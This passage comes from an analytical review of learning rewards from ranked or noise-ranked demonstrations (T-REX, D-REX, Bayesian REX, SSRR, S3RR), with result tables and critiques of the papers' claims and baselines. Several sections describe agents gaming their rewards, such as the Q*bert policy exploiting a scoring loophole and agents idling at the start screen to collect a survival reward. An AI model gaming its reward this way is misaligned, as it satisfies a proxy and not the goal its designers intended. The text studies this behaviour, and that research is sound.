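Thousands of snippet pairs look like plenty of data, but all the labels come from one ranking. Twelve demonstrations form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, and the answers for those pairs are not independent. If game 5 beats game 4 and game 4 beats game 3, then game 5 also beats game 3. A complete ranking selects one of 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, so it holds at most

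$$\log_2(12!) \approx 28.8 \text{ bits.}$$

A sample of 6,000 snippet pairs repeats each of the judge's 66 answers about 90 times, with different images each time. Drawing 60,000 pairs would add no information about which games the judge prefers.

The reward network has about 65,000 adjustable weights, which 29 bits cannot determine, so much of the learned reward must come from the images, the structure of the network and its designers' choices. For example, Brown and colleagues chose to mask the score and lives, as well as the car's race position in Enduro and the oxygen meter and count of divers in Seaquest, a submarine game. Without these masks, the network could have based its reward on the displayed score, and the experiment would have proved little.

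### Three simulated robots

The locomotion tests used three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues again trained a PPO agent on the true reward, and recorded a 1,000-step trajectory from each successive policy. T-REX received only the worst of these trajectories, in stages of rising quality. Its reward was the average output of five networks plus the simulator's standard penalty for effort. The penalty is part of the true reward, so T-REX did not have to learn that part from the ranking, though Brown and colleagues found that the penalty does not produce forward movement by itself.

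The table gives the average distance travelled. BCO (behavioural cloning from observation) copies a demonstrator from recordings that lack the actions. It first learns to predict which action leads from one state to the next.

| Robot and stage | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
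| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

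Hopper's first stage is the most impressive. Nine trajectories, whose ranking holds less than 19 bits, led to a policy that travelled almost as far as one trained on the true reward, although no demonstration got a quarter of the way. More data did not always help, since the second stage gave a worse policy than the first. (Ranking the trajectories by when the agent produced them, instead of by return, gave broadly similar distances on most stages.)

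T-REX performed poorly on Ant. With 40 ranked trajectories, it covered a distance of 7.34, compared with 54.64 for the best demonstration and about half that for BCO. Brown and colleagues attribute this to a weaker correlation between predicted and true returns.

They also write that BCO and GAIL usually fail to beat the average demonstration because both are trained to imitate. On Hopper, however, GAIL travelled further than the best demonstration at all three stages and beat T-REX at the second. It did so despite training on every demonstration in a stage without information about which were good, whereas BCO trained on the best one and T-REX had the ranking.

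### Eight Atari games

For Atari, Brown and colleagues gave GAIL better data than they gave BCO and T-REX. GAIL learned from ten games, with actions included, played by the policy that had produced the best of the twelve demonstrations. BCO and T-REX learned from the twelve demonstrations without actions.

The last column of the table below comes from a later experiment in the paper on D-REX, a successor to T-REX that generates its own rankings. T-REX's sigmoid rewards survival, so a policy might score well merely by staying alive. To test this, Brown and colleagues trained PPO with a reward of 1 at every step, whatever happened in the game, and otherwise used the same set-up as for D-REX.

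| Game | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 686.0 | 3,335.7 | 568 | 355.5 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 14.5 | 221.3 | 13 | 0.28 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 84 | 39.8 | 586.8 | 8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 | not run |
| Pong | −6 | −15.6 | −2.0 | −21 | −21 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 627 | 32,345.8 | 150 | 0 | 17,073.8 |
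| Seaquest | 600 | 373.3 | 747.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 332.9 | 1,032.5 | 88 | 370.2 | 624 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration and both imitation methods in seven of the eight games. In the published abstract, Brown and colleagues describe the result as often more than twice the best demonstration, which is fair. On the conference's web page, they instead claim an improvement of more than an order of magnitude on multiple tasks. T-REX improved that much only on Q\*bert, by a factor of 40. The next largest improvements were about sevenfold, on Breakout and Enduro.

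The results for a constant reward make T-REX's seven wins less impressive. A constant reward contains no information about any demonstration, yet it beats the best demonstration given to T-REX in five of the seven games where Brown and colleagues tried it, though only narrowly in Pong and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider, it also beats T-REX.

Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because a player can keep either game going almost indefinitely by doing nothing. Rewarding survival therefore teaches an agent nothing, and agents trained on the constant reward scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest. T-REX scored 586.8 and 747.3, so its reward must have captured something about playing well. In Breakout, T-REX also scored more than three times as much as the constant reward.

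### High scores from inaccurate rewards

Brown and colleagues tested the learned reward as well as the policy trained on it. They collected games from a wide range of policies, including some much better than any demonstration, and plotted predicted returns against true returns. They rescaled the predictions to the range of the true returns, so the plots test order and proportion but not scale.

In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, predicted returns kept rising with true returns well beyond the demonstrators' range. The relationship was weaker in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero, and the results differed among these three games.

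In Q\*bert the reward extrapolated poorly, yet the policy got the highest score relative to its demonstrations of any game. The player hops around a pyramid while a snake called Coily chases them. The policy trained with PPO learned to make Coily jump off the edge repeatedly, scoring each time, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues attributed a similarly high Q\*bert score to a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. A policy trained with the constant reward scored 17,074 there, so a score in the tens of thousands does not require a reward that reflects what earns points.

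In Pong the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. All twelve demonstrations were defeats, the narrowest by six points. The longer defeats were probably the closer ones, so a preference for length would fit the ranking. That preference stops being useful once a player is good enough to win quickly. The policy's average score of −2 beats every demonstration, but it still means the policy usually lost or nearly drew.

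In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blowing up walls, rescuing people and destroying enemies. T-REX scored zero, although one of its demonstrations had scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

A learned reward may be wrong about unusual players even when its predicted returns agree with true returns for ordinary ones. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, froze all but the last layer of T-REX's trained networks and sampled 100,000 versions of that layer according to how well they explained the same rankings. Averaged over those versions, the Breakout reward ranked four ordinary policies correctly. But it predicted a return of 6,256 for a policy that never releases the ball and truly scores zero, compared with 21.5 for the best of the four. A policy trained with PPO on this average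 reward had a predicted return of 88 and a true score of 392.5, far above the best demonstration. It did well because PPO never found the idle behaviour, which had the highest predicted return.

Length may explain part of the agreement between predicted and true returns, since better players usually last longer. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, removed that explanation for a related method, Bayesian REX. It learns from the same twelve demonstrations, but its network also trains on other tasks, such as predicting the next state. They recorded people playing Beam Rider in four styles for exactly 1,000 steps each:

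| Style of play | True score | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 1,092 | 12.4 |
| Plays badly | 396 | 10.7 |
| Moves and shoots but tries to miss | 176 | 8.4 |
| Never shoots and seeks out enemy fire | 0 | 6.6 |

The learned reward ranks good play, bad play and deliberate missing in the right order, and survival cannot explain this. The sizes of the gaps, which the ranking did not supply, are wrong. The learned reward differs less between good and bad play, which are 696 points apart in the game, than between bad play and deliberate missing, which are 220 points apart.

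### When the ranking is wrong

The results so far used rankings based on the true return. To see how much ranking error T-REX tolerates, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring trajectories in the sorted list of nine from Hopper's first stage. They measured the share of pairs in the wrong order and trained nine times at each level of error. Performance held up reasonably well until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

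Nine trajectories make 36 pairs, so a 15% error rate means about five pairs are in the wrong order. The test covers a mild kind of error. Each swap of neighbours in the ranking reverses only one pair, and at low error rates the reversed pairs are mostly trajectories of similar quality. The labels also stay consistent with one another because the result is still a complete ranking.

In a harder test, Brown and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watch pairs of the Atari demonstrations and choose the better one or answer "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and kept the most common. They dropped ties and pairs where most workers were unsure, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

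| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, crowd labels | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
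| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |

With these labels, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The paper's main text reports worker accuracy of 63% to 88%, but this range excludes Enduro, where the labels were only slightly better than guessing and the policy scored almost nothing.

These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. Beam Rider's score rose when more than a third of its labels were wrong, and Q\*bert's doubled with a quarter wrong, but the constant reward also does very well in both games, so the labels may have contributed little. Breakout and Space Invaders are better evidence because their scores stayed well above the constant reward's, though their labels were also the most accurate. Rewarding survival achieves nothing in the other two games, Seaquest and Enduro. T-REX beat the best demonstration by 9% in Seaquest,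 but its score collapsed in Enduro.

### Novice players

People also play differently from half-trained agents. Brown and colleagues took twelve recordings of novices per game from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, all with different scores, and ranked them by score.

| Game | Best novice | Average novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
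| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0.0 |

Like Hero, the two games on which T-REX failed require the player to find a way through a maze while balancing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. On Ms Pacman, T-REX scored below even the average novice. T-REX can therefore learn from human play, but it seems to need a game in which one kind of progress matters most.

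### How strong was the competition?

Adversarial methods were known to fail on Atari before T-REX appeared. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) adapted AIRL to images and gave it demonstrations from a policy trained on the true score. Their plain version never did better than random play in Atari games. An improved version scored some points in Enduro, but far fewer than the expert's 400 or more.

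They traced part of the problem to the discriminator. A stack of Atari frames has 28,224 numbers, and with too little data the discriminator memorised the expert's recorded games. It then rejected new games by the same expert, so its output gave the policy little information about good play. Training the discriminator on several past batches of the policy's play, instead of only the latest, reduced the problem without eliminating it.

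Brown and colleagues cite this work and call their GAIL results consistent with it. Although they had tuned GAIL on Breakout and Pong with expert demonstrations, it scored 0.28 on Breakout and −21 on Pong. T-REX can therefore train on images where GAIL, as they ran it, could not. Because the data and the training method both changed, the comparison doesn't show that rankings contain more information about the reward than demonstrations do.

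BCO was also a weak baseline because it inferred the demonstrator's actions using a model trained on 20,000 steps of random play. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues used ordinary behavioural cloning with recorded actions, and it came close to the demonstrators' average in most games. For example, it scored 29.75 in Breakout, where the demonstrators averaged 34.5, and 530 in Seaquest, where they averaged 524. GAIL also scored higher than it had in the T-REX paper, with 554 in Seaquest and 1,778 in Beam Rider, though its demonstrations were better too. A clone that matched the average of T-REX's own demonstrations would still score lower than T-REX in every game except Hero, where it would score about 6,700 and T-REX scored zero.

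Later imitation methods have not changed that picture much. In *SQIL*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) run reinforcement learning on demonstrations without learning a reward. They report better results than behavioural cloning and results competitive with GAIL's across a set of tasks that included Atari. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) compared imitation methods on six Atari games with expert demonstrators and "sticky" actions, which make the games less predictable. Behavioural cloning collapsed in most of the games, and ValueDICE, a newer method that also learns from demonstrations alone, did poorly in all six. The methods that worked better could ask the expert for help during training.

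T-REX's reported Atari scores also overstate its typical performance, because Brown and colleagues trained each policy from three random seeds and reported only the seed with the best average over 30 games. If results across seeds are roughly normally distributed, the best of three will average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The paper does not report how much the Atari scores varied across seeds, so readers cannot judge T-REX's stability from its tables.

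Two follow-ups by members of the same group give some idea of how much the outcome depends on the fitted reward. Brown and Niekum, and later Brown and colleagues with Bayesian REX, fitted new rewards to the same twelve demonstrations. In each study, they trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the single most probable reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | 2019, average | 2019, most probable | 2020, average | 2020, most probable |
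|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 878.7 | 1,842.6 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 392.5 | 419.7 | 390.7 | 393.1 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 450.1 | 569.7 | 487.7 | 135.0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 967.3 | 570.7 | 734.7 | 606.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,437.5 | 1,440.2 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 |

The main result holds up well, since 23 of the 25 policies beat the best demonstration, but the size of the improvement varies widely. With the same 66 comparisons, scores ranged from 879 to 5,870 on Beam Rider and from 135 to 587 on Enduro. Some of this variation probably comes from PPO and from differences in how the methods scaled their rewards. These follow-ups covered only the five games where T-REX's reward had extrapolated well, so they do not show whether a learned reward can do so in the other three.

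In the Bayesian REX paper, Brown and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on small, randomly generated grid worlds, which demonstration-based IRL can handle. They compared Bayesian REX with Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over rewards from demonstrations and has to solve the MDP again for every candidate reward. When both methods received the same suboptimal demonstrations, with a ranking for Bayesian REX, Bayesian REX always performed clearly better. It still performed better when they used a version of Bayesian IRL that could use labels for good and bad demonstrations. With more than five ranked suboptimal demonstrations, Bayesian REX also matched, and occasionally beat, Bayesian IRL with the same number of optimal ones.

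When both methods received only optimal demonstrations, the result reversed, and Bayesian IRL was significantly better with more than five demonstrations. In this setting, Bayesian REX had to create its own comparisons by ranking random behaviour below the expert's.

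## Rankings produced without a judge

T-REX needs someone to rank the recordings, and its score in Enduro fell sharply when crowd workers ranked them badly. Two methods avoid the need for a judge by inferring the ranking from how each recording was produced. One assumes that a learner improves with practice, so it ranks later attempts above earlier ones. The other adds random actions to a policy and assumes that more randomness makes the policy perform worse.

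### Later attempts as better attempts

For T-REX's three simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also sorted the demonstrations from the main experiment by date instead of by return. On most stages, the resulting policies travelled about as far as those trained on the true ranking. They beat BCO and GAIL on every stage except Ant's second. On Hopper's second stage, GAIL had beaten the policy trained on the true ranking, so the less accurate ranking gave a better policy there, probably because of variation between training runs.

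The test was easier than real use would be. The PPO agent trained on the true reward, so it could be expected to improve. The true returns also determined which trajectories went into the test, since each stage consisted of the worst ones. Without that selection, the data could include a plateau in the agent's training, where later attempts are no better than earlier ones and ranking them by time is no better than guessing.

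### What a learner's choices reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same situation with proofs instead of experiments. In the simplest version, a learner chooses one action per round for T rounds and sees the reward each time. A predictor sees only the choices and has to estimate the reward function. The proofs rely on one of two assumptions about the learner, instead of assuming that later choices are better than earlier ones.

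The weaker assumption is that the learner has "no regret". Regret is the total that the best single action would have earned minus the total the learner earned, and a no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The predictor can guess that the learner's latest action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a predictor that acts on those guesses has at most one point more regret than the learner. If the learner's regret is at most √T after T rounds, the predictor's is at most 101 points after 10,000 rounds, or about 1% of the maximum possible reward.

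The predictor learns nothing reliable about the other actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner that picks the first action in every round. It has no regret if the first action is worth 1 and the rest 0, or if all the actions are equally good. Its choices are the same in both cases, so any predictor must keep making errors of a fixed size in at least one of them. Similarly, the expert who always drives to the charging pad doesn't show how much the alternatives are worth.

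The stronger assumption is that the learner picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is its current estimate of the action's reward, and that these estimates converge to the truth. Such a learner never stops picking worse actions some of the time, and we can infer the rewards from how often it picks each action. For example, suppose β = 1 and a learner with accurate estimates picks three actions 665, 245 and 90 times. The logarithms of the ratios 665/245 and 245/90 are both about 1, so the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, up to an added constant. Unlike a ranking, these counts show how much better one action is than another.

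Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper limit on this method's error that is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest action. The estimated reward for an action the learner hardly ever takes, such as driving into the ditch, can therefore stay badly wrong for a long time. The method also requires a known β. The researchers concede that the model fits people poorly, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know every reward exactly.

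None of this justifies ranking attempts by date. A no-regret learner may do worse one month than the month before, as long as its average regret keeps falling. The proofs do not rule out ranking by date either, because their worst case is a learner that never makes a mistake and so leaves nothing to rank. T-REX's agent, by contrast, began badly and passed through many levels of skill.

### Adding noise to a clone

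Most recordings do not come from a learner in training. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced later in 2019, starts from ordinary unranked demonstrations and creates the worse attempts itself:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a schedule of noise levels. The Atari schedule was 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.02, and the robots had 20 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 0.95.
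3. At each noise level ε, run the clone K times. At every step it follows its own choice with probability 1 − ε and otherwise acts at random. K was 20 for Atari and 5 for the robots, which gives 100 trajectories in both cases.
4. For any two trajectories with different noise levels, label the less noisy one as better. Trajectories from the same level count as equal.
5. Run T-REX on these labels to get a reward function.
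6. Train a new policy on that reward with reinforcement learning, and return it.

A judge's ranking of twelve Atari games gives T-REX up to 29 bits of information about the task, but D-REX's labels give none, because they would be the same whatever the true reward was. Everything D-REX learns about the goal comes from the demonstrations and the assumption that they are better than random play. D-REX is therefore closely related to demonstration-based IRL. Brown and colleagues describe two older maximum entropy methods, which contrast demonstrations with random or disturbed trajectories, as special cases of D-REX with one noise level and a linear reward.

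The noise works by showing which features depend on the demonstrator's choices. Features that become rarer as noise increases are probably good, and features that become more common are probably bad. If a feature is equally common at every level, Brown and colleagues argue, it probably does not matter. But a clumsy demonstrator can break this rule. Suppose the rover's driver reaches sunny cells by muddy routes, and the clone's averages change with noise as follows:

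| Noise | Sunny cells | Muddy cells | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The true return falls as noise increases, as D-REX assumes, so these averages are in the right order. But sun and mud fall together, with sun falling twice as much as mud. Among linear rewards of a given size, weights in the proportion (2, 1) minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on these averages, and these weights wrongly reward mud. A judge could correct the error by comparing two runs with equal sun and different amounts of mud, but D-REX would rank them by their noise.

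D-REX also needed some human judgement in practice. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues added four recordings in which the player did nothing for 500 steps, and ranked them below random play. Without these, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the agent trained with PPO sometimes stayed at the start screen to collect it. They acknowledge that this adds some domain knowledge to the learned reward.

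### Does more noise mean worse play?

Brown and colleagues say they prove that, with high probability, the clone's expected return falls at each step up in noise. Their appendix proves less than that. It assumes that each state has one best action, that the clone finds it with a fixed probability β, and that the states visited are independent of each other. With A possible actions, the probability of a suboptimal action is then

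$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\beta) + \varepsilon\left(\beta - \frac{1}{A}\right).$$

Noise therefore increases mistakes only if β is greater than 1/A, that is, if the clone does better than random guessing. With four actions and β = 0.6, the share of suboptimal actions rises from 40% without noise to 75% at full noise. With β = 0.2, it falls from 80% to 75%, so D-REX would rank the trajectories backwards.

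Counting mistakes doesn't measure returns, because a mistake may end the game or have no effect on the score. The appendix treats compounding errors separately, deriving a limit on how much worse the noisy clone can perform than an expert. That limit rises with the noise, but this doesn't prove that the actual loss rises too.

The experiments support the assumption better than the proof does. On Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games, average returns fell almost steadily as noise increased, until they reached the level of random play. In most of the Atari games, however, a little noise helped, because a clone without any could get stuck, for example by never releasing a new ball in Breakout. The lowest noise level in the Atari schedule is therefore 0.02.

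### When beating the demonstrator is guaranteed

D-REX's Theorem 1 gives a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward must beat the average demonstration. It covers learned rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The condition is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; d_\Phi + \frac{2\,e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, the true return of the best possible policy minus the average true return of the demonstrations. On the right, d_Φ is the largest difference in any one feature expectation between the best policy and the learned policy, and e_max is the largest error of the learned reward in any state.

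The proof adds up the ways the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The difference in the features they visit contributes at most d_Φ. The learned reward may also undervalue every state the best policy visits by e_max and overvalue every state the learned policy visits by the same amount. This adds 2e_max per step, or 2e_max/(1 − γ) when discounted over an endless run. If the total is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall, the learned policy must outperform the demonstrator.

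The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10 for a discount of 0.9 and 1,000 for a discount of 0.999. Suppose reinforcement learning works perfectly, so that d_Φ is 0, and the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.05:

| Discount γ | Shortfall needed | Shortfall of 5 in total | Shortfall of 0.2 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | more than 1 | guaranteed | guaranteed (2) |
| 0.99 | more than 10 | not guaranteed | guaranteed (20) |
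| 0.999 | more than 100 | not guaranteed | guaranteed (200) |

The condition is hardest to meet in tasks that give a reward only once, such as reaching a charging pad, because the possible improvement is fixed while the error allowance grows with the horizon. If the demonstrator loses a little reward at every step, the possible improvement also grows with the horizon, and the loss per step only has to exceed twice the largest error.

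That largest error is hard to keep small because it includes states that neither policy visits. A Breakout reward that gives a huge predicted return to a player who never releases the ball would fail the condition, even if PPO never found that behaviour. Nobody can check d_Φ without having the best policy. The theorem also applies to a reward learned by any method, so it doesn't show that rankings are better than demonstrations.

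### Eight wins out of nine

For the main test, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from partly trained PPO agents. The table gives average true returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Task | D-REX | GAIL | Cloning | Best demonstration | Average demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,072.0 (1,574.2) | 2,700.2 (692.3) | 943.8 (208.4) | 1,167.9 | 1,029.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 972.9 (96.1) | 85.2 (86.0) | −115.9 (179.8) | 187.7 | 187.7 |
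| Beam Rider | 7,220.0 (2,221.9) | 1,778.0 (787.1) | 1,268.6 (776.6) | 2,216.0 | 1,524.0 |
| Breakout | 94.7 (16.5) | 0.3 (0.4) | 29.8 (10.1) | 59.0 | 34.5 |
| Enduro | 247.9 (88.4) | 62.4 (24.0) | 83.4 (27.0) | 134.0 | 85.5 |
| Pong | −9.5 (9.8) | −3.4 (3.8) | 8.6 (9.5) | 14.0 | 3.7 |
| Q\*bert | 22,543.8 (7,434.1) | 737.5 (311.4) | 1,013.8 (721.1) | 850.0 | 770.0 |
| Seaquest | 801.0 (4.4) | 554.0 (108.8) | 530.0 (109.8) | 720.0 | 524.0 |
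| Space Invaders | 1,122.5 (501.2) | 364.8 (139.7) | 426.5 (187.1) | 930.0 | 538.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task except Pong. In HalfCheetah, the clone performed poorly, with a negative return, but the reward learned from its noisy versions still led to a policy with five times the demonstration's return.

On Hopper, GAIL scored 628 higher on average and varied less. That difference is only about 1.6 standard errors if the standard deviations describe 20 runs of each policy, so it does not prove that GAIL is better. But GAIL scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration it learned from, which undermines the claim that imitation cannot outperform the demonstrator.

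In Pong, the demonstrators usually won, but the policy trained with D-REX usually lost, and its worst game was a 21–0 defeat. It scored lower than both plain cloning (8.6) and training with a constant reward (−5.3), so the learned reward hurt performance in this game. In the other six games, D-REX beat the constant reward, and its worst score was higher than the demonstrator's worst.

T-REX learned from weaker demonstrations than D-REX, but with a true ranking it scored more than twice as much in Breakout and Enduro. An agent trained on a constant reward scores zero in Enduro, so survival alone cannot explain the gap there, and the true ranking may have provided information that D-REX's noise-based ranking did not. D-REX scored higher in Beam Rider and slightly higher in Seaquest and Space Invaders.

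Like T-REX's Atari scores, these are the best of three seeds, so they don't show how stable the results are across seeds. The standard deviations describe only how much the chosen policy's return varied from run to run.

### Fitting the fall in performance

D-REX uses the noise levels only to put trajectories in order. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that this discards information. They consider three trajectories with increasing noise and predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, D-REX's loss is lowest when

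$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}.$$

The two terms that contain r₂ push it away from its neighbours, and they balance only at the midpoint. The formula does not include the noise levels, so a trajectory with 1% noise would get the same return as one with 50% noise, halfway between the returns for no noise and full noise.

This describes the loss fairly but exaggerates the problem. The proof treats r₂ as a free number, whereas D-REX adds up rewards for individual states. A trajectory with 1% noise passes through nearly the same states as a noise-free one, so the network can hardly give it a return halfway between those of the noise-free trajectory and random play.

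Chen and colleagues then measured how performance actually falls. They added noise to fully trained agents in five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks, and found that an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fitted the results well:

$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}} + y_0$$

Here η is the noise level, c sets the height of the drop, k its steepness, x₀ its position and y₀ the starting level of the scale. The curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% for the relationship they attribute to D-REX. The Atari evidence is weak because each curve had four adjustable parameters and only five noise levels to fit, while the MuJoCo curves had 20.

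Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), uses the curve in three phases:

1. Run AIRL on the demonstrations to get a policy and a first reward. Add noise to the policy, and use the first reward to estimate the return of each noisy trajectory.
2. Fit a sigmoid to these estimates, which smooths out the first reward's errors.
3. Train a second reward network so that its total along each trajectory matches the sigmoid's value at that noise level.

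In an invented example with c = 3,000, k = −15, x₀ = 0.25 and y₀ = 0, the target return is 2,931 without noise, 2,920 at 1% noise and 69 at 50% noise. The halfway rule would give both noisy trajectories a target return of about 1,466.

AIRL's first reward is reliable mainly for behaviour close to its own policy, so Chen and colleagues also introduced Noisy-AIRL. It adds noise to the policy during AIRL training to expose the reward to worse behaviour, and reweights the samples to correct for that noise.

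They tested both methods on three robots, with five sets of noisy trajectories each. They used five sets because different random seeds produced different trajectories, which strongly affected the results. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true returns, with the standard deviation across the five sets.

| Robot | D-REX, cloned data | SSRR, cloned data | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL data | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL data |
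|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 (0.028) | 0.883 (0.052) | 0.860 (0.018) | 0.941 (0.025) |
| Hopper | −0.023 (0.129) | −0.050 (0.031) | 0.880 (0.017) | 0.940 (0.008) |
| Ant | 0.621 (0.024) | 0.649 (0.071) | 0.199 (0.010) | 0.970 (0.006) |

The full SSRR method (last column) is clearly more accurate than the original D-REX (first column), and it is stable across the five sets. But the halfway rule can't be the main reason, because the two methods' correlations differed by less than 0.04 when both received cloned data, and both were close to zero on Hopper. Most of SSRR's advantage on Hopper came from better trajectories. The choice of loss made a large difference only on Ant, and only with data from AIRL or Noisy-AIRL.

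The near-zero correlation on Hopper seems surprising given D-REX's original success on the same robot. One difference is that Chen and colleagues switched off the rule that ends a run when Hopper or Ant falls. They explain that with the rule on, a run's true return depends almost entirely on its length, so even a constant reward correlates nearly perfectly with the true return. Brown and colleagues do not report switching the rule off, so any agreement they saw on Hopper may partly reflect how long the robot stayed upright.

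The policies trained on SSRR's rewards had returns of 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant. Those trained on D-REX's rewards, learned from the same demonstrations, had returns of 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185. The best demonstrations had returns between 1,085 and 1,253. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained policies only on the learned reward, out of five, that correlated best with the true reward. Someone without the true reward could not make that choice, so these are best-case returns for both methods.

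They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five demonstrations. The ball came back 32% faster than in the demonstrations, and the stroke succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for AIRL. The speed is an average over ten successful strokes only, and they did not compare the result with D-REX.

SSRR loses some of the simplicity of rankings because it gets its first estimate of the reward from AIRL, a demonstration-based IRL method. AIRL uses adversarial training, which has performed poorly on Atari. If AIRL infers the wrong reward from the demonstrations, fitting a sigmoid can smooth its estimates but can't correct them, because the fit adds no independent information.

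### Other ways to make a policy worse

Random actions may not degrade a policy enough. A cheetah robot that acts at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards does much worse. Noise also has little effect if it falls in an unimportant part of the trajectory. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) therefore replaces the noise in SSRR with systematic handicaps. The resulting method, S3RR, trains AIRL several times and handicaps each training run with fewer demonstrations, a smaller network, or a stronger penalty on large network weights.

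They did not run D-REX. The SSRR and D-REX results in the table below come from the 2020 experiments, which used different demonstrations, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3RR, fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| S3RR, smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
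| S3RR, weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |
| D-REX | 0.845 | 1,619 | 0.621 | 2,185 |

The weight penalty worked well on HalfCheetah, where the policy earned 181% more than SSRR's. (Chen and colleagues write 415%, the difference between the two returns when each is expressed as a percentage of the best demonstration's return.) But on Ant, all three versions earned less than the average demonstration, which returned 1,298, and less than half as much as D-REX's policy.

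As with noise, nobody checks that the handicaps produce the intended order. S3RR assumes that a stronger weight penalty gives a worse policy. Chen and colleagues found that AIRL performed well with penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10, so the method ranked a good policy last.

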